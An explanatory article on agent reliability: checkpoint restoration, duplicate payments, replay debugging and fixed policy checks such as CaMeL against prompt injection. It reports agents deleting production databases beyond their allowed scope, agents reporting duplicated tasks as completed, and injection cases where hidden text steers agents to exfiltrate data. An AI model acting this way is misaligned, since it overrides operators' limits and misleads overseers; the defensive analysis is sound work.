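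Waiting longer before checking helps if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

The agent may not tell users about the duplicates. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

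### Five ways to resume from the wrong state

As with the payment to Bob, a framework can restore a checkpoint perfectly and still leave the agent in a situation that could never have arisen without the restoration. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort these failures into five types. They looked for them by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint using the system's own recovery function.

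| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers that it checked a file, but the file has gone back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The record of passed tests dates from after a repair, and the code from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
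| A random step comes out differently | A second random selection of tests misses the one that found a fault | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint has no record of an outside action | The agent creates a second access key and loses track of the first, which still works | 2.3% |

The five systems failed in different ways. E2B, which saves a whole virtual computer including its memory, had neither of the first two failures. Hermes and Cline, which save the files an agent works on, often combined files and conversation history from different moments. Even with E2B, a step came out differently in about half the runs, because a complete copy of the computer doesn't determine what the model writes next.

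For these percentages, Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task. Whether such a difference causes harm depends on the application and on what an attacker can do. The researchers turned a sample of 30 findings into attacks, and all 30 succeeded, but they assumed that the agent was already following malicious instructions.

The 2.3% figure is also a poor guide to the risk of duplicate payments. Most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so few runs took actions outside the system that could be repeated. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 further workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between each action and its record. When the workflow acted before recording the action, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded the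 action as done before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping the action. Because every test included a deliberate failure at this point, the results don't show how often such failures occur.

### Drawing a risky decision again

When a step comes out differently after a restoration, the new result may be worse. Suppose a model that reviews payments wrongly approves a fraudulent one with probability p. If it makes the decision n times and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

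1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With n = 50, it is about 64%. Wu and colleagues call this effect "retry amplification". The same formula applies to sampling many answers to a harmful prompt, but here the extra samples come from a recovery feature.

The 18% applies only if one wrong approval is enough to do damage, either because each approval takes effect before the next restoration or because someone keeps restoring the agent until it gives the answer they want. If the agent crashes nine times before acting, and nobody chooses when to stop, only the tenth decision takes effect and the risk is still 2%.

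The draws may not be independent either. Suppose the average error rate is 2% because the model approves one fraudulent payment in ten with probability 20% and always rejects the rest. Ten draws then give an average risk of

0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 8.9%

On a deterministic engine with an unchanged prompt and seed, all ten decisions would be identical, so repeating them would add no risk. An executor can get the same protection with any model by saving the first decision outside the checkpoint and reusing it after every restoration, even though this also means reusing a wrong decision.

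### Changing how the transfer works

Several remedies for duplicate payments work best in combination. Suppose the $500 pays Bob's invoice number 42. A safer executor could handle the transfer like this:

1. Before contacting the bank, the executor records the intended action: pay Bob $500 for invoice 42, status "pending". It keeps this record outside the checkpoint, where a restoration can't erase it.
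2. The executor, not the model, creates the idempotency key and saves it with the record.
3. The bank pays, and the executor saves the result.
4. The agent crashes, and the framework restores it. The model writes a new request with its own reference number.
5. The executor finds that invoice 42 already has a recorded payment with the same payee and amount. It discards the model's number and returns the saved result, so the agent continues as if the bank had just answered.
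6. If the model instead asks to send $600, or to pay Carol, the request doesn't match the record. The executor stops and asks for a new approval.

The "pending" status matters because the executor may crash between recording the payment and making it. If the payment were recorded as "paid", the restored agent would skip a payment that never happened, as in Wu and colleagues' workflows. A "pending" record doesn't show whether the payment was made, so the executor can send the request again with the saved key.

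The record also has to be specific. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their runs whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now". If the record contains "pay this month's rent" and the agent resumes in June, it may pay for June instead of May.

#### Where the key comes from

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* recommends that a program generate one key per operation, save it, and use it for every attempt, including after a restart. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* suggests deriving the key from the operation's inputs, so that a retry always produces the same key. Deriving the key this way is risky if the model writes those inputs, because it may write them differently on a retry and so produce a new key.

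*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period. If the model changes the payment's description from "dinner" to "dinner on Friday", the key changes and the bank pays again. A retry in the next time period would also get a new key. But two separate payments with identical content in the same period would share a key, so the bank would make only one of them.

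An invoice number avoids these problems because it identifies the debt, whatever words the model uses. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, prove more generally that an executor can't tell from a tool's name and the text of a call whether the call repeats an old action or starts a new one, so it needs a trusted record that links each call to an action. If a transfer has no invoice, something other than the model has to assign it an identifier, such as the program that received the user's instruction.

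The key works only if the bank accepts it and still has it stored. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, or after 30 days in the newer version of its service. If the agent crashes on Friday and an operator restores it on Monday, a retry with the original key could cause a second payment. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) advises developers to check that the longest possible delay between two attempts is shorter than the time the provider keeps the key. Stripe tells developers that after 24 hours they should find out what happened to the original payment and not retry with either the old key or a new one.

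The receiver must also save the key together with the action. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls and saves each call and its key in separate steps. If the system stores the call but doesn't receive confirmation, it releases the key, and a retry can record the call again. The paper bases this on a reading of the code and reports no actual duplicates. Saving the call and its key in a single database operation prevents this problem.

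If a service accepts no keys, the executor must again risk either repeating an action or missing it. AWS recommends attempting actions such as charging a card at most once, and retrying only actions that are safe to repeat.

#### Matching the new request to the old one

To return a saved result, the executor must recognise that two differently worded requests are for the same action. ACRFence would use a second language model for this, so developers wouldn't have to write a rule for every tool. The model would ignore details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that identify the intended action, such as the payee and amount.

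Zheng and colleagues had not implemented ACRFence when they published the paper, so their experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't test this solution. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it. Bob may get $1,000 if the model mistakes a retry for a new payment, while the opposite mistake gives the agent a receipt for a payment that nobody made. For payments, ordinary code can compare the payee, amount and invoice exactly. This makes the check deterministic, but a developer must choose the right fields for each tool.

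The executor may also have no result to return if it crashed before saving the bank's reply. It then has to look up the payment or resend the request with the saved key.

Telling a capable model that software will check for duplicates can make it less careful. Li tested a protective layer that told agents it would verify an action before any identical retry, although it couldn't detect delayed requests any better than the model could. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of the runs with delayed requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

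#### Approving a different action

A restored agent may have good reasons to do something else, so blocking every change would defeat the purpose of letting it try again. ACRFence would stop a request that differs from the original, show the agent what it did before, and require it to explicitly start a separate branch. This makes the change visible but doesn't by itself require a person's approval.

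In the follow-up paper's example, a school allows an agent to buy one laptop. The agent pays one supplier, returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another, and might then pay the second supplier too. Idempotency keys can't prevent this because the two payments are different requests. The proposed executor keeps a log of approvals and payments that remains intact when the agent returns to a checkpoint, and it checks every new action against the school's rule, so it would refuse the second purchase. The proofs assume that every tool call passes through this executor, so they don't cover an agent that can reach the supplier in some other way.

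A person who approves a new request needs to see the old one. "Pay Carol $500" may look reasonable alone, but not next to a record that Bob has already received the money for the same invoice. If Bob was the wrong payee from the start, the executor will match every retry to the original, mistaken payment and report that the payment succeeded.

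## Replaying failed agent runs to find the fault

When an agent pays Bob twice, an engineer has to find out why. Running the agent again may not help, because the model may write a different plan that pays him only once. The engineer needs to replay the original run, and programmers have had tools for doing this with ordinary software for years.

### Saving what comes from outside

One such tool is rr, a debugger that Robert O'Callahan and colleagues developed at Mozilla. Most of what a program does follows from its instructions and the data in its memory. The rest depends on outside inputs, such as file contents, network messages, clock readings and the moments when the operating system interrupts the program. rr records these inputs and supplies each one at the same point on replay, so the program does exactly what it did before. It also runs only one thread at a time, which makes the order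 of the threads' steps easy to record and repeat. Once rr has recorded a run that fails, even a bug that occurs once in a thousand runs appears in every replay.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this principle to agents. The recorder saves the model's replies like any other outside input, and the ordinary code between them can run again. Temporal uses the same idea to finish a run after a crash, while a debugging tool replays a finished run, often on another machine.

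### Recording at the network

Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents agrepl, a tool that records an agent's network traffic without any change to the agent's code. According to agrepl's *Getting Started*, it works like this:

1. The engineer types "agrepl record" in front of the command that normally starts the agent.
2. agrepl starts a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the internet. Agents encrypt their traffic, so agrepl makes the agent trust a certificate of its own, which lets the proxy read the messages.
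3. The proxy saves every request and response, including those to the model.
4. To replay the run, the engineer starts the agent through agrepl again. The agent's own code runs as before, but the proxy answers each request with the saved response and sends nothing to the internet.

Isolating the replay from the network makes it safer as well as more accurate. An engineer can replay the double payment a hundred times without paying Bob again, because no request reaches the bank.

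The proxy has to match each request to its saved response. Mudasiru defines a function that computes a key from each request, and the proxy looks up the response under that key. Requests often contain details that change every time, so an overly strict comparison will miss repeats. Docker's agent tool cagent has a similar recorder, which puts tool call identifiers into a standard form before comparing requests, according to Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent*.

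Looser matching risks returning the wrong response. The agrepl roadmap includes "fuzzy" matching of requests. A fuzzy matcher might treat Hydari and Iqbal's two database queries, one for "active" customers and one for "active" or "pending" customers, as the same request and return the wrong list.

In Mudasiru's tests, all 250 replays of five workloads reproduced the recorded run, and a typical step took 98.3% less time because the agent didn't have to wait for the model or other services. However, a proxy records only network traffic. Searches of local files, tools inside the agent's own program and reads from its memory may never send a network request, according to a talk by the developers of a rival tool, summarised by AI Engineer (2026). The same is true of reading the computer's clock, so if the agent puts today's date in its prompt, tomorrow's replay will send a different request from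 the recorded one.

*NovaFabric* (2026) replayed the model's saved answers but sent tool calls to the live tools, so a tool could return a different result than in the original run. A follow-up, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), also replays saved results for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. By default, it stops the replay as soon as anything differs from the record.

### Strict and permissive replay

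*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework that records every goal, model call, tool result and new fact as an event in an append-only log. The software computes the agent's state by processing the log from beginning to end. Pieces of code called behaviours react to new events, sometimes by calling the model or a tool, and add their results to the log.

For each model call, ActiveGraph hashes the whole request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions, and saves the reply under that hash. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. On replay, a request with the same hash gets the saved reply.

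The two replay modes handle changes differently. Strict mode runs the behaviours again, compares each event they produce with the log, and stops with an error at the first difference. Permissive mode, the default for loading a run, uses saved replies where the hashes match and calls the model where they don't.

If an engineer edits the prompt at step 20 of a 40-step run, permissive mode uses saved replies for the first 19 steps and gets a new one for step 20. That new reply becomes part of later requests, so most of the remaining steps probably need new calls too. In strict mode, the engineer gets an error at step 20.

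Strict mode also catches code that depends on something outside the log. Like Temporal's workflow code, ActiveGraph's behaviours must not read the clock or draw random numbers directly, but nothing enforces this rule. A behaviour that puts the time into its output will pass a permissive replay but fail a strict one. Nakajima calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", which is slightly too strong, because code that behaves differently at weekends could pass every strict replay done on a weekday.

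ActiveGraph can also fork a run by copying the log up to some step and continuing from there with a changed setting. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) later tested when this is sound, at 317,296 possible cut points in 5,540 public logs. The software could rebuild the agent's state at every cut point, but at 11% of them the log contained a model request without its reply, so the run couldn't simply continue. At another 38%, the run could continue only if the software used a saved reply instead of repeating the call.

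Forking can't reverse anything outside the log either, such as the payment to Bob.

### Seventy-one failed runs

A replay can match the original run in some respects and differ in others. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) measured how much the result depends on which respects are compared. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps, such as a phone, Gmail and Spotify. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They then reran the recorded code without calling a model, so only the execution of the plans could differ.

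AppWorld uses random numbers, for example when it creates the tokens that prove an agent has logged in. Liu and Lu tried two ways of controlling them:

- **Declared settings:** they rebuilt the settings recorded for the original runs, including a random seed of 123.
- **Repeated resets:** they used the same settings but also set the random number generator back to 123 before each recorded block of code.

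They replayed every run twice under each control, 284 replays in total, and compared the replays with the original in three ways. The first check covered all the text the code printed, which the original agent had read. The second covered 12 files listing the changes to the apps' databases, which had to match byte for byte. The third covered the verdict of AppWorld's own test program, including how many of its tests passed and failed. They counted a run as accepted only if both its replays matched.

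| Checks applied | Accepted with declared settings | Accepted with repeated resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished within the time limit, even when Liu and Lu raised it to ten minutes, so its final state is unknown.

The login tokens explain most of the gap in the first row. A token contains an expiry time that AppWorld draws at random, so a different random number changes the printed text. With declared settings, 25 runs failed the first check for this reason. When Liu and Lu let their code continue to the end, 24 of those runs finished with the right database changes and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished. All 41 runs with at most one login passed every check under both controls. Of the 30 runs with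 more logins, one passed with declared settings and 27 with repeated resets.

Another four runs printed the right text and got the right verdict, but their databases differed. Liu and Lu compared the stored data directly to check that the difference wasn't just in how the files listed the changes. The phone app's data did differ, including its password reset codes.

An engineer who checks only whether the task still fails would accept almost every replay, but one who compares all the printed text would reject 25 replays under the declared settings. A different login token in that text is usually harmless to fixed code. But if a model continues from that point, the text becomes part of its prompt and could change its next plan.

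The result also depends on when the database changes are exported, because AppWorld's test program leaves some of the software connected to a different copy of the database. Liu and Lu exported the changes before the verdict. If they had done so afterward, the accepted runs in the first row would have fallen from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, even though the replays would have been the same.

### A matching pair that diverged

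One run had 65 blocks of code, 20 logins and 1,365 requests to the apps. It passed all three checks under both controls, and a comparison of every row in the databases found no difference. But the two replays left the random number generator in different states, and none of the checks covered the generator's state.

Liu and Lu then ran one more line of code in each replay, which requested a password reset code for the same email address. Both replays printed the same success message but stored different codes. When Liu and Lu set the generator to the same seed just before this line, the codes matched. They did the whole comparison twice, with the same result.

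Either reset code would work, so this difference is harmless. A second test on the same run revealed a more serious difference. The 20 logins created 20 different tokens with declared settings, but the same token every time with repeated resets, as in the original run. The code printed only the first token, so the printed output still matched. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out using the latest token and then tried to add a playlist using the first one.

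With declared settings, logging out cancelled only the latest token, so the first token still worked and the program added the playlist. With repeated resets, the two tokens were identical, so logging out cancelled both and AppWorld rejected the request. An engineer who tested a repair on one of these replays could mistake a difference caused by the replay for an effect of the repair.

Liu and Lu didn't test any real repairs, so they can't say how often this would mislead someone. The runs also come from one old version of AppWorld and one model. A check of 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard found no such differences.

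### Saving the position in the random stream

An engineer may prefer to start a replay mid-run, from a snapshot of the agent's state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. The test used 24 states from a benchmark whose simulated tools fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a model, so any divergence had to come from the environment.

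| Comparison | Diverged, 5% failures | Diverged, 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another, no seed | 17 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Restored copies with one another, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the original run, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the original run, random position saved | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The second and third rows can both be true because a copy restored with the same seed restarts the sequence of random numbers. Suppose the original run has used 40 random numbers when the engineer takes the snapshot. Whether its next tool call fails depends on number 41, but in every restored copy it depends on number 1. The copies therefore agree with one another but not with the original.

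Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that unrelated random numbers would have caused divergence in 45% and 84% of states, so setting the seed gave little or no protection. Saving the random number generator's position with the snapshot removed every divergence. Replaying the run from the beginning also worked, because the replay drew the same random numbers.

The final grade was the same in every case, so a developer who compared only verdicts would have wrongly concluded that the snapshots worked perfectly, as in the last row of Liu and Lu's results. Comparing the copies only with one another would have led to the same mistake.

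### Asking the model again

An engineer can use a faithful replay to establish what happened, such as what the model read, which tool it chose and what the tool returned. But the record contains only replies to the original prompts, so a replay can't show whether a different prompt would have prevented the failure. To find that out, the engineer has to run the new prompt several times, because the model's answers vary between runs.

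In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the mistake is in the decision one step earlier. Another language model could read the transcript and guess which step was at fault, but Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best such method identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

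Causal Agent Replay instead tests each step by keeping the recorded actions before it, asking the model to decide again, and letting the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run still fails. An engineer can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model.

Comparing the steps requires some care, because redoing an early step also redoes everything after it. Suppose that a model faced with the refund message makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, and that the tool call always follows from the decision:

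| Step that the model redoes | Steps kept from the record | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | None | 30% |
| Decide what to do | Lookup | 30% |
| Call the refund tool | Lookup and decision | 100% |

Redoing the lookup seems to help as much as redoing the decision, but only because the model then makes the decision again too. Shah therefore blames the last step where asking the model again still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

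The number of reruns determines how much the engineer can conclude. If 3 of 10 reruns end in a refund, the 95% confidence interval used in the paper is 11% to 60%. If 30 of 100 do, it is 22% to 40%. Testing every step of a 20-step run 100 times would take 2,000 continuations.

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Shah tested the method on an artificial system that fails this way. The figures imply that each mistake recurs 30% of the time when its step is redone. Redoing the first step also redoes the second, so the chance of failure falls from 100% to 0.3² = 9%, an apparent effect of 91 percentage points. Redoing only the second step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, even though redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91.

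Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be fixed. Keeping one mistake on its own raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30%. Keeping it when the other is already in place raises the chance from 30% to 100%. The average contribution of each step is therefore

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

and the two add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

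These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but Shah tested it only on artificial systems with known answers. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, because real ones could issue a refund on every rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah doesn't report how closely the restored runs match the original. If a restoration loses some hidden state, as in AppWorld, the software could attribute the effect of that loss to the step under test.

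### Testing a repair against an old decision

Some repairs change the executor instead of the model or its prompt. An engineer can test much of such a repair without calling the model again, by checking whether the new code handles the same decision correctly.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output at each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route through its program. Developers mark these points in the code, so the recorder can cover tools that never use the network. In cut-point replay, the engineer chooses which points use saved outputs and which run live with new code.

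In one example, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares. The model passes the number 1,000 to the trading tool, which treats it as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The repair adds a limit on the value of a trade. The test feeds the model's old decision to the repaired tool and passes if the tool rejects it.

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a live file. In all six, the test failed on the original code and passed on both the repaired code and versions with harmless edits. A replay that used only saved outputs also failed on the repaired code, because it never ran the tool and the record still contained the harmful result.

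They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded request, and 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored. None of the 141 allowed the recorded harmful action. But one recording tests only one request, so a changed limit that still blocks the $190,000 sale might allow a sale of $50,000.

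A fixed program stood in for the model in all six incidents, so the tests don't show what a real model would do after a refusal. It might ask the customer what they meant, or split the sale into smaller orders that each stay under the limit. Only reruns with the model can show how often it does either.

### What an auditor learns from a match

An auditor may want to know whether an agent treats the same case the same way each time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares repeated runs of agents that review suspicious transactions or repair faulty financial data. The paper calls these runs replays, but they are reruns, because the model makes its decisions again.

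The comparison can be limited to the final decision, the set of tools used, or the order of the tools. A full record would also include the arguments and results of every call. Runs that match on the full record also match on the tools and their order, but two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still reach different decisions.

Khatchadourian measured the first three levels in 2,957 runs on invented cases. On the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases. It used the same set of tools on 56% and called them in the same order on 26%. On the transaction task, GPT-OSS 20B called tools in the same order on 92% of cases but made the same decision on 86%.

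An auditor who looks only at decisions could miss differences in tool calls. In one case, a record contained a negative price for a trade. Claude decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called a tool that alerts a human in only one of them.

Even the matching decisions in this case are uncertain. If the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text, it recorded "quarantine" by default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. The logs also lack many of the tools' arguments and results, so Khatchadourian couldn't compare full records. An auditor who needs to know whether two runs looked up the same customer would have to save that information from the start.

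The rate of agreement also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so the hosted models had fewer chances to disagree.

For coding agents, *reproducible agent trajectory* proposes a way to test the record itself. The auditor starts from the code as it was before the run, repeats the agent's edits and commands, and checks that the files and outputs match exactly. A mismatch can expose an invented record, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as a newer software package on the auditor's computer.

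None of these comparisons tests whether the agent was right. An agent that dismisses every suspicious transaction without investigating would match perfectly from run to run, even on the full record, but miss every crime. In Khatchadourian's results, a version of the model Granite 3.3 that never called a tool scored 100% on all three measures. To catch such an agent, the auditor has to compare its decisions with the correct ones, or check whether the evidence it collected supports them. Khatchadourian defines a measure for the second check, but the saved logs contain too little evidence to apply it.

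## Fixed rules between the plan and the action

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. According to PocketOS's founder, the deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

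Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a request to delete the volume to Railway's API, its interface for other programs. The token was valid, so the API deleted the volume immediately, as it would have for any other program. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API didn't. Railway later recovered the data from backups.

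The API executed the plan exactly. A more deterministic API would have deleted the same volume, because the plan was based on the agent's mistaken assumption that the volume belonged only to the staging environment.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze on changes, and that the agent had been told not to proceed without a person's approval. Those instructions were part of the model's input. They may have made a deletion less likely, but no software between the model and the database enforced them. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

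Railway changed its API so that every deletion now takes effect after 48 hours. This rule doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### A guarantee over every plan

Suppose a program checks each action just before it runs. Let C(a, s) be its verdict on action a in state s, and let the executor carry out the action only if the verdict is "allow". However the model arrived at its plan, the executor never carries out an action that the check denies. If h(P) is the chance that plan P leads to such an action, then

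h(P) = 0 for every possible plan P

The average over all plans is therefore zero too, whatever probability the model gives to each plan. This remains true at a high temperature, with a new version of the model, or when an attacker controls it. In the invented example with 2% harmful plans, the rule caught only three quarters of them, but a rule that caught them all would prevent all the harm even if every plan the model wrote were harmful.

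The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the check. A check in Railway's API covers every program that calls the API, whereas a check inside Cursor would not cover another program that used the same token. Permissions work the same way. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment. AWS's *Predictable task execution* recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs, so that an unexpected decision can affect only the systems the agent is allowed to use.

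Determinism makes the check easier to test, but this guarantee doesn't depend on it. A check that denied every forbidden deletion and randomly allowed or denied the others would protect the database just as well, although it would block some permitted deletions. Suppose a deletion rule depends on whether the volume is for staging, production or an unknown purpose, whether a person has approved the deletion, and whether a recent backup exists. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. An engineer can't test every plan that a model might write, but can test all 12 combinations once and expect the same results after release. An auditor can also rerun the check on the recorded facts to confirm why it allowed an action.

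A language model would be a weaker check than a fixed rule, because an agent could repeat a forbidden request until the model wrongly approved it. Willison (2025) makes a similar point in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, arguing that if a filter detects 99% of attacks, an attacker can keep looking for one it misses.

A check that denies everything also satisfies the guarantee. Developers therefore have to measure how many useful tasks the agent still completes.

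### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that protects agents against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the model in an email, web page or file that the agent will read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's title and Bob's email address. CaMeL gives this request to a privileged model, which writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version might look like this:

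```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = ask_reader("document Bob wanted", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, file)
```

The privileged model writes this program before anyone opens the notes, and it never sees what they contain. "ask_reader" calls a second model, the quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no access to tools. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send all the user's files to Eve, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't add a line to the program and can only return a value for "address" or "title".

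An attacker could still replace Bob's address in the notes with Eve's. The program would then run the right steps with the wrong address. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, and the CaMeL paper pointed out this gap in it.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where data came from. Its own interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its sources and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their tags, as does anything the program later computes from it.

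Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. When the program reaches its last line, the address's tag shows that it came from an untrusted file, so the system can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

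The two parts protect against different faults. Separating the models stops outsiders from adding steps to the plan. It would not have helped PocketOS, where no attacker was involved and the model itself produced the bad step. Only a policy on deletions could have stopped that step.

### Completed tasks and blocked attacks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces, banks, messaging systems and travel services, along with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own defence on this benchmark with CaMeL and with Progent, which checks individual tool calls against written rules.

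| System | Successful attacks, of 629 | Tasks completed under attack, of 629 | Tasks completed without attacks, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 | 29 |
| Progent | At least 20 | 337 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 20 fewer than Progent | 356 | 59 |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the other two. A competitor adapted CaMeL for this test, so the results may not show the design at its best. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49.

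Their results also help explain the failures. In 22 tasks, the program didn't do what the user wanted under either CaMeL or their extended version, CaMeLoT. Both systems' rules blocked another 17. Only CaMeLoT completed the last nine, mostly where CaMeL had blocked a plan because of facts that emerge while the program runs, such as who can read a file. So the rules rejected at least 17 legitimate tasks with no attacker present. For example, a rule against paying account numbers found in untrusted files stops payment of genuine invoices as well as forged ones.

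CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter or reword the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because a CaMeL program is usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

The table shows no successes in 629 attempts, but the true rate could still be about 0.5% at the 95% confidence level. CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it, because the design prevents an attacker's text from reaching the model that writes the plan.

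Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that GPT-5.5 without CaMeL also resisted all 949 attacks on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. They warn that this doesn't show general immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. Two systems can therefore both resist every attack in a test even when there is reason to expect only one of them to resist a new attack.

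### When agents pass instructions to each other

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when a main agent delegates work to other agents that each run CaMeL separately.

A user asked the main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database, and a third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents behaved correctly because their privileged models never saw the data. But the main agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, "Send this summary to Julie", and the third agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the outside address.

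The researchers prove that this problem is general. If a system has multiple agents that can pass tool results to each other in their instructions, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction can't contain anything that came from a tool. The data travel separately, with their tags, as variables that the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't read. For example, the instruction might be "Send the attached content to the attached recipient", with the summary and Julie's name stored as variables.

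Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the figures were 36.1%, 0.5% and 0.0%. These experiments used no policies on individual tool calls, so the improvement came entirely from keeping untrusted data out of the plans.

In the team's tests on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures arose because the model had to write the whole plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program.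 In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the main agent's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

### Rules for individual calls

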